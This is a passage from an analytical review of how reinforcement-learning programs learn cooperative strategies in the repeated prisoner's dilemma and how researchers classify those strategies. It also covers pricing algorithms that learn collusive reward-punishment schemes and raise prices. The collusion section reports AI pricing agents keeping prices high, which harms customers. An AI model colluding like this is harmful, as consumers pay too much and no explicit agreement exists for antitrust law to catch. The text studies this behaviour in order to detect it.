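| Other | 23.2 | 10.7 | 0.8 |

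On a like-for-like comparison, SFEM assigned a named strategy to nearly all of the programs whose tables matched none. It labelled about 12 percentage points of them Always Defect, 8 tit-for-tat and most of the rest Always Cooperate. It did the same in the other five treatments with δ of at least 0.90, where the true share of tables that match no named strategy ranges from 6.5% to 25.5% and SFEM's estimate never exceeds 0.5%. At δ = 0.95 and R = 32, SFEM gives 33.9% of programs one of the two tit-for-tat labels, about twice the true share of 17.1%.

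Some of these relabelings are harmless. For example, a program might defect after DC and DD but cooperate after CD. Once it defects, its own last action is always D, so CD cannot recur and it defects forever, whatever the opponent does. The table-readers counted this program as "other", while SFEM would label it Always Defect, which correctly predicts everything it will do. Two of the 16 forms behave this way, and they could account for much of the extra 12 points, though the published figures do not break down the "other" group.

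The extra tit-for-tat labels matter more. One form of table cooperates only after DC, and it was common enough in a related version of the experiment that the researchers reported it separately. Suppose two such programs are defecting and one is forced to cooperate once. They then take turns cooperating, as two tit-for-tat players would. The two strategies differ only after CC, when tit-for-tat cooperates and this program defects, so they look the same unless the second or third deviation happens to produce CC. Someone who relied on the label "tit-for-tat" would wrongly expect to be able to build lasting cooperation with this program.

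SFEM's own measure of fit does not reveal the problem. The estimated σ in this treatment is 0.99, so about 500 of the 50,000 recorded moves fail to match, which would allow two mismatches for each of the 232 programs with unnamed tables. The fit is still high because most of the 50 rounds are routine repetition, which almost any candidate with the right on-path behaviour predicts correctly. Only a few rounds test what a program does off the path.

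### What people and programs play

The next table gives the true strategies, read from the programs' tables, in the six treatments where δ is at least 0.90. At lower values of δ almost all programs learned to defect, except when R was 48 and δ was 0.75.

| | δ = 0.90, R = 32 | δ = 0.90, R = 40 | δ = 0.90, R = 48 | δ = 0.95, R = 32 | δ = 0.95, R = 40 | δ = 0.95, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
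| Always Defect (%) | 67.5 | 43.1 | 3.3 | 33.6 | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| Always Cooperate (%) | 1.7 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Tit-for-tat (%) | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 18.5 | 6.0 |
| Grim trigger (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (%) | 1.2 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 10.3 | 18.4 | 9.9 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift (%) | 0.1 | 7.2 | 56.2 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 64.2 |
| Alternate or other (%) | 24.2 | 18.4 | 6.5 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 9.7 |
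| *Cooperation rate, programs (%)* | *9* | *39* | *66* | *38* | *55* | *60* |
| *Cooperation rate, people (%)* | *36* | *80* | *89* | *52* | *83* | *88* |

People cooperated differently. In the four treatments that Kasberger and colleagues ran themselves, SFEM attributed between 83% and 95% of play to tit-for-tat and grim trigger, including versions that forgive a defection or two before punishing. It found practically no win-stay-lose-shift or win-shift-lose-shift. The fit was good, with σ between 0.96 and 0.99, so few people were likely playing strategies far from those on the list.

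The treatment most favourable to cooperation, with the highest reward and discount factor, has the largest share of win-shift-lose-shift, at 64.2%. Two programs that follow this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate in only half the rounds. When R is 48, raising δ from 0.90 to 0.95 makes cooperation more attractive, yet the cooperation rate in the table falls from 66% to 60% because more programs learn win-shift-lose-shift.

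The cooperation rates need to be compared with care because the human averages include people's first games, while the programs were measured only after training. In their last game, people cooperated between 86% and 99% of the time. The programs' cooperation rates also depend on how much they explore. With 50 times as much exploration, they cooperated slightly more than people at δ = 0.95 with R of 40 or 48. But at δ = 0.90 and R = 40, their cooperation rate dropped from 39% to about 20%, compared with 80% for people. The difference in strategies between people and programs is more stable, as long as each program trains with a single partner. Cooperative programs still relied mainly on win-stay-lose-shift and win-shift-lose-shift, with more of the former.

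### How programs learn win-shift-lose-shift

Win-shift-lose-shift looks like a poor strategy. Against Always Defect, it alternates between earning 12 and 25, while the opponent alternates between 50 and 25. It is also never a symmetric subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players use the same strategy and neither could gain by departing from it after any history. Kasberger and colleagues attribute its popularity to how the entries for a few states change during learning. The steps are easiest to follow with R = 48 and δ = 0.95.

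1. Suppose both tables currently favour defection in every state. Play stays in DD, each program receives 25 per round, and the entry for defecting after DD drifts towards 500.
2. The entry for cooperating after DD changes only when a program tries it. If the entry for defecting sinks below it, the program switches and cooperates after DD.
3. If the partner is still defecting, the program receives 12, the entry for cooperating falls, and the program soon switches back. If the partner happens to switch at about the same time, both receive 48 and both entries rise.
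4. Both tables still favour defection after CC, so the next round is DD, and after that both cooperate again. The programs are now in the cycle, and the entry for cooperating after DD climbs towards 736, the value of 48 and 25 in alternation.
5. Exploration fades out before either program discovers that it could do better, and the policy stays as it is.

The last step is surprising because a program could take 50 instead of 48 by defecting when its partner cooperates. Its next state would then be DC instead of CC. Both programs defect after either state, so play would still return to DD in the following round. The true gain from defecting is therefore exactly 50 − R, or 2 points on a total of 736.

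A program has to estimate that gain from its table, and the DC row may be out of date. Programs in the cycle pass through CC every second round but reach DC only when one of them explores. The entry for defecting after DC may still reflect the time when the partner always defected, when it was worth about 500. Its correct value is now 724. Cooperation after DD survives as long as

R + δ × Q(CC, D) > 50 + δ × Q(DC, D)

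which means that the entry for DC must be too low by more than (50 − R)/δ. That is 2.1 points when R is 48, 10.5 when R is 40 and 18.9 when R is 32.

By a rough calculation, the program needs 8 visits to correct the error when R is 32, 17 when R is 40 and 29 when R is 48. This assumes that the DC entry starts at 500, the other entries are accurate, and each visit closes 15% of the gap. Exploration alone provides about 20 visits to each entry, many of them before the cycle begins. These figures fit the shares of win-shift-lose-shift at δ = 0.95, which were 2.2%, 8.9% and 64.2% for the same three values of R.

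The researchers tested the explanation by changing the exploration and the starting values. When they kept ε at 5% or more throughout training, win-shift-lose-shift became less common but did not disappear, while win-stay-lose-shift and Always Cooperate became more common. In the most favourable treatment, the cooperation rate rose to 92%. Starting values mattered much less, and the same strategies emerged from five other sets, ranging from very pessimistic to very optimistic. This is a little surprising because the explanation begins with the value of an untried entry, but early exploration probably overwrites most of the starting values before the programs settle down.

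Theoretical work supports the first steps of this account. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that programs with suitably optimistic starting values and no exploration move from Always Defect to win-shift-lose-shift, and then to win-stay-lose-shift, where they stay. The last two strategies differ only in their response to CC, so the second change only requires the value of cooperating after CC to overtake the value of defecting. Programs that end training with win-shift-lose-shift may have stopped halfway, which would also explain why more exploration favours win-stay-lose-shift.

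Kasberger and colleagues describe win-shift-lose-shift as previously undocumented, but the cycle it produces had already appeared in Schaefer's *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). Schaefer simulated Q-learning programs that never stop exploring, with 150,000 combinations of payoffs and settings. The cooperative pairs mainly did one of three things: both always cooperated, both played win-stay-lose-shift, or they alternated between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Two programs that simply switch action every round can produce the same alternation, so identifying win-shift-lose-shift also requires knowing how the programs respond to CD and DC.

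### Which strategies can survive further learning

Theory can also predict where learning should stop. A pair of strategies is a learning equilibrium if each is the best reply to the other in all four states, so that more experience would not change either table. Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, looked for such equilibria among the 16 memory-one forms. For each form, they assumed that both players used it, calculated the eight entries of the resulting table, and checked whether the higher entry in each row was for the action that form prescribes.

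Only Always Defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift passed. Always Defect passes in every case, and grim trigger passes wherever its threat is strong enough to support cooperation. With Kasberger and colleagues' payoffs, win-stay-lose-shift passes if the discount factor δ is above (50 − R)/(R − 25), which is 0.67 when R is 40 and 0.09 when R is 48. When R is 32, the formula gives 2.57, so no discount factor is high enough. Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, extended the search to all 256 pairs, including those in which the players use different strategies, and found no other equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma.

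Win-shift-lose-shift fails the check in the DD row, where it requires cooperating to have a higher value than defecting. With R = 48 and δ = 0.95, the correct values are 735.9 for cooperating and 737.9 for defecting. The 2-point difference is the gain from defecting again. Tit-for-tat fails because it handles mistakes badly. After a lone defection, players who keep copying each other take turns defecting and average 31 points a round, which is less than R. It is better to cooperate twice in a row and restore mutual cooperation.

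Win-stay-lose-shift fails the condition for an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, although Kasberger and colleagues treat it as one in their experimental study. A player who defects against it earns 50 and then 25 before cooperation resumes, which is worth 73.75 over the two rounds after discounting, while cooperating in both is worth only 62.4. The study remarks that programs with a lot of exploration nevertheless learn Always Defect 92% of the time, but their failure to settle on win-stay-lose-shift is not a mistake, because defecting against it earns more.

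Most of the trained programs are not at a learning equilibrium. Even in the most favourable treatment, only Always Defect (3.1%) and win-stay-lose-shift (9.9%) appear in any equilibrium pair, so at least 87% of programs hold tables that more experience would change. The theory assumes that each player learns the best reply to a fixed opponent and sees every state as often as it needs to. In the experiment, both programs learn at once, and exploration has almost stopped after 10,000 rounds. Their policies then stay the same for 100 million rounds, which shows that the programs have stopped learning anything new but not that they have found the best reply.

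The same lack of experience helps to explain why grim trigger is absent even though it is an equilibrium in eleven of the twelve treatments. Usui and Ueda trained a program against a fixed grim-trigger opponent and found that it reached some states too rarely to estimate their values. It reached DC only once per game, because the opponent never cooperated again after the program's first defection. With a low discount factor, the program wrongly learned grim trigger, and it learned Always Defect only when the opponent made occasional errors. Meylahn and Janssen calculated that two grim-trigger players who explore 10% of the time spend less than 3% of rounds in mutual cooperation. Programs that learn grim trigger's four responses are therefore likely to be defecting when exploration ends, and the table-readers then count them as Always Defect.

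### Describing programs with human strategies only

A researcher who could not read the tables might well start with the strategies that people use. Kasberger and colleagues tested this approach. For each treatment, they kept only the strategies with an estimated share of at least 5% among human players, ran SFEM on the programs' moves with this shorter list, and compared the fit with that of the full list.

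| | σ with all 25 candidates | σ with human strategies only |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.75, R = 48 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| δ = 0.90, R = 32 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| δ = 0.90, R = 40 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| δ = 0.90, R = 48 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 32 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 40 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| δ = 0.95, R = 48 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

In the three treatments where practically every program defects, the shorter list of human strategies fits as well as the longer list. In all the others, a likelihood-ratio test rejects the shorter list, meaning that the longer one fits better than chance would explain. But with 50,000 moves per treatment, the test can detect very small differences, so the drop in σ is more informative.

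The fall to 0.65 is about what one would expect from the programs' true strategies. Most of the programs alternate between C and D in step with their partners. Tit-for-tat gets all of these moves wrong, because it predicts cooperation after CC and defection after DD. Grim trigger, which predicts permanent defection, is right half the time, as is a lenient strategy that keeps cooperating. If the human strategies match half the moves of the 64.2% of programs that play win-shift-lose-shift and a little over 90% of the other programs' moves, the average is 0.65.

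The programs play with almost no noise, and the strategy missing from the human list can be stated in one line. Kasberger and colleagues were able to add it to the list because they could read the tables. A reader who saw only the percentages from the human list could wrongly conclude that the programs cooperate much as people do, with some noise.

A low σ can reveal that a strategy is missing from the list, but only if that strategy differs from the listed ones in ordinary play. Win-shift-lose-shift makes unusual moves in ordinary play, so leaving it off the list lowers σ sharply. At δ = 0.90 and R = 32, almost a quarter of the programs have tables that are on neither list, but σ is 0.99 with either list because most programs defect in ordinary play.

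## Q-learning agents with longer memory or changing partners

A Q-learning program with two rounds of memory has 16 rows in its table, and one with three rounds has 64. Kasberger and colleagues trained both kinds in the same twelve treatments. They made exploration fade more slowly so that random choices alone would still use each table entry about 20 times. The exploration rate fell below 1% after 9,000 rounds of play for programs with one round of memory, about 35,000 for those with two, and about 141,000 for those with three.

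The researchers had all of these tables but did not sort them by hand, because many differ only in rows that play never reaches. Instead, they used SFEM with the same 25 candidates and the same forced deviations. They trusted it because it had worked well with one round of memory, although even there it labeled nearly all the programs whose tables matched no candidate as familiar strategies. A more direct check would have been to have a computer compare each table's responses with those of every candidate, which is almost instant, and count the tables that match none, but the researchers report no such count.

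### Grouping strategies into families

Kasberger and colleagues sorted 20 of the 25 candidates into four families: eight versions of tit-for-tat, five of grim trigger, four of win-shift-lose-shift and three of win-stay-lose-shift. Strategies in a family react similarly but look back over different numbers of rounds or open differently. Grouping makes the estimates more reliable. Strategies in the same family often prescribe the same moves, so SFEM can estimate their combined share better than their individual shares.

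The next table shows SFEM's estimates for δ = 0.95 and R = 48, the treatment most favourable to cooperation. The "other" row includes a few rare members of the families.

| | One round of memory | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-shift-lose-shift, one-round version (%) | 64.2 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift, two-round version (%) | 0.0 | 41.0 | 16.2 |
| Win-shift-lose-shift, three-round version (%) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
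| Tit-for-tat family (%) | 10.2 | 16.0 | 16.2 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift (%) | 10.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always Cooperate (%) | 10.3 | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Always Defect (%) | 3.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Alternate between C and D (%) | 1.3 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Other candidates (%) | 0.1 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| *Fit parameter, σ* | *0.99* | *0.88* | *0.84* |
| *Cooperation rate (%)* | *60* | *49* | *46* |

As memory lengthens, the win-shift-lose-shift family's share rises only slightly, from 64% to 67% to 70%, but its members cooperate less often with each other. A pair of programs using the one-round version cooperates every second round. The two-round version cooperates only after two rounds of mutual defection, so a pair using it cooperates every third round, and a pair using the three-round version cooperates every fourth. This helps explain why the cooperation rate falls while the family's share rises.

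Members of the same family can also do badly against each other. Suppose a program with the one-round version plays one with the two-round version, and both have just defected twice in a row. Both cooperate once, then both defect. After that, the one-round program cooperates every second round, while the two-round program never cooperates because two mutual defections in a row never happen again. The one-round program averages 18.5 points a round and the two-round program averages 37.5.

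The tit-for-tat family includes suspicious tit-for-tat, even though two players using it defect forever, while two using tit-for-tat cooperate forever. With three rounds of memory, δ = 0.95 and R = 32, the family's share is 49%, half of which is suspicious tit-for-tat. In a separate analysis, Kasberger and colleagues counted every candidate except Always Defect and suspicious tit-for-tat as cooperative. By that count, longer memory did not significantly change the share of cooperative strategies. It raised the share of strategies that overlook a first defection by 2 to 3 percentage points, and the share of those that punish and then forgive by 6 to 7 points.

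### A poorer fit without any mistakes

σ falls sharply, from 0.99 with one round of memory to 0.88 with two and 0.84 with three. In a 50-round record, the average program therefore departs from its assigned strategy about six times with two rounds of memory and eight times with three. σ falls in all six treatments with δ of at least 0.90, though at R = 32 it rises slightly when the third round is added. The lowest value is 0.83, at δ = 0.90 and R = 48.

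When a person's move doesn't match the strategy assigned to them, the person may have slipped or the label may be wrong. A trained program that has stopped exploring does not slip, and SFEM again used only the moves of the partner that followed its own policy. The shortfall in σ therefore measures how badly the candidate strategies describe the programs, although Kasberger and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

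The record starts in the middle of play and SFEM has no data on what happened just before, so a correct candidate could miss the first two or three moves. That could explain at most 4 to 6 points of the shortfall of 12 to 16. The list fitted human players better, with a σ of 0.99 in the same treatment, even though people make mistakes.

The average does not show how many programs have a bad label. With three rounds of memory, each program's label might get eight of its 50 moves wrong, or a third of the labels might fit no better than a coin toss while the rest fit perfectly. The published estimates do not distinguish these cases, and SFEM's shares add up to 100% in both.

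Longer memory also made the programs' behaviour more complicated. Once two programs stop exploring, they must eventually repeat a sequence of actions. The sequence lasts one round if they steadily cooperate or defect, and two if both use the one-round win-shift-lose-shift. Across the twelve treatments, the sequence was on average 0.5 rounds longer with two rounds of memory than with one, and 0.8 rounds longer with three. Since programs in about half the treatments do little but defect, the increase in the others must be roughly twice as large. The two programs also took the same action less often, by 9 percentage points with two rounds of memory and 12 with three.

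Many programs with longer memory received labels for strategies that need at most one round of memory. In the table above, nearly half the programs with two rounds of memory received such labels. Only 16 of the 65,536 possible memory-two tables depend on the last round alone, so these programs probably match their labels only in the rows that came up during play. Deliberately building a strategy that needs its full memory is also hard. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) lists as an open problem how to do so efficiently without accidentally producing a strategy that needs less memory.

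### Stable strategies that are not on the list

Longer memory also creates new learning equilibria, pairs of strategies that further learning would not change. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, considered the memory-two strategies too numerous to check one by one and instead derived a condition that any symmetric equilibrium must meet. The condition is based on the fact that if the opponent's next move does not depend on the round before last, the player's best reply does not either. It leaves 2,048 strategy tables, or one in 32, though these may not all be equilibria.

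Ueda proved that three particular strategies can be. Delayed grim trigger cooperates only if both players cooperated in the round before last, and delayed win-stay-lose-shift applies its usual rule to that earlier round. The third, all-or-none, cooperates only if the players' actions matched in each of the last two rounds, so a lone defection costs both players two rounds of mutual defection. With Kasberger and colleagues' payoffs, the discount factor must exceed these values:

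| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Delayed grim trigger | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | never | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Delayed win-stay-lose-shift | never | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| All-or-none | never | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The delayed strategies in effect play two games, one in the odd rounds and one in the even rounds. They punish a defection two rounds later, so δ² replaces δ, and each threshold is the square root of the ordinary one. All-or-none works if the gain from defecting, 50 − R, is less than the loss from two rounds of punishment, (δ + δ²)(R − 25). Ueda's theorem adds a second condition that would raise the last two thresholds to 0.56 and 0.40, but the values in the proof satisfy every equilibrium inequality without it.

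Delayed grim trigger is not among the 25 candidates, and it shows how a missing strategy can produce a misleading label. Suppose two programs using it already defect in the even rounds but still cooperate in the odd ones. They alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, like a pair using win-shift-lose-shift. If a forced defection in round 21 then ends cooperation in the odd rounds too, the partner defects from round 22 on. Always Defect matches about 40 of the partner's 50 moves, more than win-shift-lose-shift does, although the partner cooperated half the time until then. Nobody has reported that Q-learning programs learn this strategy, so it is only an example of the kind of misfit that σ could reflect.

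Ueda also proved that equilibria with short memory remain equilibria when the players can remember more, so win-stay-lose-shift is as stable with three rounds of memory as with one. Yet at δ = 0.95 and R = 40, its share falls from 18.8% with one round to 0.8% with two and 0.2% with three. The incentives have not changed, so the cause must be how the programs learn or SFEM's failure to recognize imperfect versions of the strategy.

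### The effect of training settings

The next table shows how changes in training affect the percentage of cooperation in two treatments. All the programs remember one round, except in the rows that mention memory.

| | δ = 0.90, R = 40 | δ = 0.95, R = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 39 | 60 |
| Most optimistic starting values | 43 | 75 |
| 50 times as much exploration | 20 | 91 |
| Exploration never below 5% | 3 | 92 |
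| Two rounds of memory | 42 | 49 |
| Two rounds of memory, 50 times as much exploration | 17 | 100 |
| *People* | *80* | *88* |

More exploration lowers cooperation in one treatment and raises it in the other, and it also changes which strategies the agents learn. In the four treatments with δ of at least 0.90 and R of at least 40, Kasberger and colleagues varied the amount of exploration so that exploration alone would use each entry of a memory-one program between 4 and 1,000 times. The share of win-stay-lose-shift rose throughout this range, and it was the most common strategy from 100 uses per entry upwards. The share of Always Defect fell at first and then stayed at about 22%.

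The most striking result in the table is that programs with two rounds of memory cooperate in practically every round when they explore 50 times as much as in the main version. With the main version's exploration, they mostly cycle and fit the candidates poorly. Much of the complexity described above may therefore come from stopping exploration early rather than from memory itself. More exploration also went with shorter repeating sequences across all settings, which is consistent with this explanation. It is unclear whether the candidates also fit better with more exploration because, for longer memory, Kasberger and colleagues published σ only for the main version.

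In the same four treatments, about 70% of memory-one programs learned Always Defect when the learning rate α was 0.05, compared with about 20% when it was 0.10 or above. Kasberger and colleagues call its effect "muted" because it was not significant in a regression over all settings, but a straight-line regression can easily miss a jump at the low end of the range.

Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the opposite pattern in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*. Their programs also remember one round, but they learned win-stay-lose-shift when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high, and Always Defect under other settings. The exploration schedules probably explain the disagreement. Ding and colleagues kept exploration at a small constant rate, so a slow learner had time to correct its table. In the other experiment, exploration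 faded out, which may have left a slow learner with whatever table it had by then.

Starting values made little difference to the strategies but affected cooperation. In the main version, the Q-table entries start at the value of earning 6 points a round forever, which is less than the worst payoff in the game. When Kasberger and colleagues raised this to 12, 31 and 50 points, the cooperation rate at δ = 0.95 and R = 48 rose from 60% to 63%, 68% and 75%. This is consistent with the proof in *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that optimistic starting values can lead programs out of mutual defection.

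### Changing partners

In all these experiments, each program trained with one partner in a single endless game, whereas people in the laboratory change partners after every game. Kasberger and colleagues made the training more like the laboratory setup in two steps, using programs with one round of memory and the main version's settings.

First they kept the pairs together but divided training into games of random length, each with a probability of 1 − δ of ending after any round. The table gained a fifth row for opening moves, which a program used once every 20 rounds on average when δ was 0.95. Cooperation rates stayed similar, and win-shift-lose-shift and win-stay-lose-shift remained the main cooperative strategies.

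They then put the programs into groups of ten and gave each a random new partner from its group after every game. Cooperation stayed below 10% except when δ was 0.95 and R was 40 or 48. Win-shift-lose-shift disappeared, and win-stay-lose-shift nearly did. Most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger, whose share as estimated by SFEM had never exceeded 0.1% among programs that kept one partner.

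At δ = 0.90 and R = 48, people under the same arrangement cooperated 89% of the time, while the programs stayed below 10%. Weak incentives cannot explain the difference, because in that treatment grim trigger earns more than Always Defect even if a player expects only 6% of partners to use grim trigger and the rest to defect.

Kasberger and colleagues conclude that under every matching arrangement, the programs cooperate less than people (at least with the main version's settings) and use different strategies to do so. Human players combine grim trigger with tit-for-tat, but the programs in groups of ten rarely learned tit-for-tat. The researchers now limit their earlier result, that Q-learning programs hardly ever learn grim trigger, to programs with a fixed partner.

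They do not explain why the strategies change, but they note that training takes longer in a group, because all ten programs must settle before it ends, and that this could account for some of the difference. Still, the way programs learn win-shift-lose-shift suggests a reason. Both partners must start cooperating after mutual defection, and at about the same time. With nine possible partners, a program that starts doing so will usually face one that still defects, and earn only 12. Grim trigger avoids this loss because it defects after mutual defection, and each new game gives it another chance to cooperate from the start.

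Part of the change may also come from how the programs were labelled. In a single endless game, the researchers classified grim-trigger programs as Always Defect if they had left mutual cooperation. If games restart and such a program opens by cooperating, the same four responses produce different behaviour and need a different label.

A strategy label therefore describes a program trained under particular conditions. A Q-learning program that learns win-shift-lose-shift when trained with one partner may not learn it when trained with changing partners, even with the same code, memory and learning rate.

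### Learners that use neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network. The programs in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), for example, estimate the value of each action with a network that has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units. If such a program takes only the last round as input, a researcher can still recover its responses by feeding in all four states. However, the researcher loses control over the starting values, because they come from random weights. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests getting around this by letting the program first learn from completely random play. That leads it to Always Defect, and from there it can move towards cooperation. The paper's deep Q-learning programs showed the same kind of cooperation as its table-based ones.

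Other deep learners use the whole history of the game, and whether they cooperate also depends on their training partners. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks on games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed opponent with random probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four states. Without being told which kind of opponent they faced, the learners came to cooperate with each other. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, or told the agents which kind they faced, the learners ended in mutual defection.

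Weis and colleagues used three further experiments to trace how the cooperation arose. An agent trained only against the fixed opponents learned to work out an opponent's strategy during the game and play the best reply. This made it exploitable, and a new agent trained against it learned extortion, which means rewarding the other side just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative.

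In the groups of ten, by contrast, a variety of partners reduced cooperation. But those Q-learning programs met only other learners and remembered only one round, so they could not identify a partner from its earlier moves. Varied partners are not always necessary for cooperation. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) replaces the usual learning rule with a learned one, and the resulting agents reached mutual cooperation after training only against each other.

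The agents that Weis and colleagues trained pose a new problem for classification because they adapt within a single game. The best reply to an opponent who always cooperates is to defect throughout, while the best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until near the end. SFEM would probably label the same agent Always Defect from its games against the first opponent and something close to tit-for-tat from its games against the second. Each label would fit the games it was based on well but wrongly predict how the agent plays against the other opponent.

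## Pricing algorithms: is a price cut a punishment?

Two sellers earn more if both keep their prices high, but each can earn still more for a while by undercutting the other. Economists call high prices collusion only if a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, meaning a seller that cut its price would lose more from its rival's response than it gained from the cut. Prices can also be high because the sellers' programs have not learned that undercutting would raise their profits.

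Customers pay too much whether pricing programs collude or have learned poorly. High prices caused by poor learning may fall without intervention, because a firm has good reason to replace a program that misses profits but not one that colludes successfully. Antitrust policy mostly targets explicit agreements, which programs that learn to collude by trial and error never make. To find out whether programs are colluding, a regulator has to know how they would respond to a price cut.

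### Fifteen prices instead of two actions

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning programs to set prices for two similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

and firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy neither product. Two firms that met only once would each charge 1.47 and earn 0.223, which is the competitive outcome. A monopolist who owned both would charge about 1.93 and earn 0.338 on each.

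The programs chose among 15 evenly spaced prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, and remembered both prices from the previous round. That gives 225 states and 15^225 possible strategies, a number with 265 digits. A memory-one program in the prisoner's dilemma has only 16 possible strategies. Kasberger and colleagues studied that simpler game partly because strategies in pricing games are hard to describe.

Calvano and colleagues could read every table, but the responses varied so much from pair to pair that averaging them produced no recognizable pattern. They therefore looked at how the programs responded to a price cut.

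### The forced price cut

In their main experiment, 1,000 pairs of programs trained with a discount factor of 0.95 until neither policy had changed for 100,000 rounds. On average, final profits were 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers then froze the policies, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and let it return to its own strategy.

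The table shows how pairs that had settled on a price of 1.78 responded, on average, when one program cut its price to 1.58. The profits follow from the demand formula.

| | Before the cut | Round of the cut | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the program forced to cut | 1.78 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| Rival's price | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.55 |
| Profit of the program forced to cut | 0.322 | 0.353 | 0.252 |

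The cut gains 0.031 in the first round and loses 0.070 in the second. Profits then stay below normal until prices climb back, usually within five to seven rounds. Overall, the cut lowers the program's discounted profit by 3 to 4%. Across all starting prices and sizes of cut, more than 95% of cuts were unprofitable.

Calvano and colleagues had several reasons for calling this a punishment. The rival lowered its price by about 13% whether the forced cut was large or small. After a small cut, both programs went below the forced price, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to their usual level. Punishment also requires memory and patience. Programs without memory priced almost competitively, and when the researchers made the programs less patient by reducing the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell from 85% to 16%.

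The programs never learned grim trigger, which exploration disrupts here as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. In 92% of pairs, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 states. Only about half of the pairs played best replies to each other even in the states that normal play reached, though the others came close. "Reward-punishment scheme" is a much looser label than "tit-for-tat" because it describes how prices move after a cut, and a huge number of tables could produce that movement.

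Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) found that prices also fell after a deviation and gradually recovered when two firms took turns setting them. In Klein's game, each price stands for two rounds and a firm responds only to its rival's current price, so with 15 possible prices a strategy needs 15 responses instead of 225. Calvano and colleagues note that real pricing software can change prices quickly, and that being committed to a price may itself help firms coordinate. Their own programs moved simultaneously, so turn-taking cannot be the whole explanation.

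### The same pattern without a collusive strategy

One way to check the interpretation is to simplify the game so that the familiar labels apply. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) allowed only two prices, the competitive and the monopoly price, which turns the pricing game into a prisoner's dilemma. Of 1,000 pairs, 41% learned win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4% grim trigger and 3.6% Always Defect. The other 53% did not reach an equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the monopoly price about 75% of the time, so many of the monopoly prices came from pairs without a collusive equilibrium.

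They also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the forced-cut test without being collusive. Both firms charge the high price after any round in which their prices matched. If firm A alone charged the low price, both charge the low price in the next round. If firm B alone did so, both go straight back to the high price. den Boer and colleagues worked through a cut by firm A, and the same rules also give the result of a cut by firm B:

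| | Before | Forced cut | Next round | Round after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm A cuts:** A's price | high | low | low | high |
| B's price | high | high | low | high |
| **Firm B cuts:** A's price | high | high | high | high |
| B's price | high | low | high | high |

When firm A cuts its price, what follows looks like a punishment and then a return to cooperation, and firm A loses money at any discount factor above 0.27. But firm B can undercut without any consequences.

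Lopsided pairs like this were probably rare in the 15-price experiment. Both programs start out identical, so a forced cut would fall on the unpunished side about half the time. If more than a tenth of the pairs had been lopsided, more than 5% of the cuts would have been profitable. But a regulator investigating a single pair could easily be misled by testing only one side.

A cut can also be unprofitable without any response from the rival. In the earlier table, the program forced to cut lowered its price again in the next round, although the rival's last price was still 1.78. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that programs can learn reward-punishment schemes in which each program punishes itself, regardless of what the rival does. The 95% figure counts unprofitable cuts, so it does not show how often the rival punished them. Den Boer and colleagues recommend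 defining a reward-punishment scheme formally, counting how many pairs meet the definition, and testing permanent price changes as well as one-round cuts.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) also used a market simple enough to interpret the strategies. The most successful programs learned win-stay-lose-shift, which supports the punishment interpretation for those programs. When people played against the programs, prices varied greatly because people chose very different strategies.

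### Punishing a price increase

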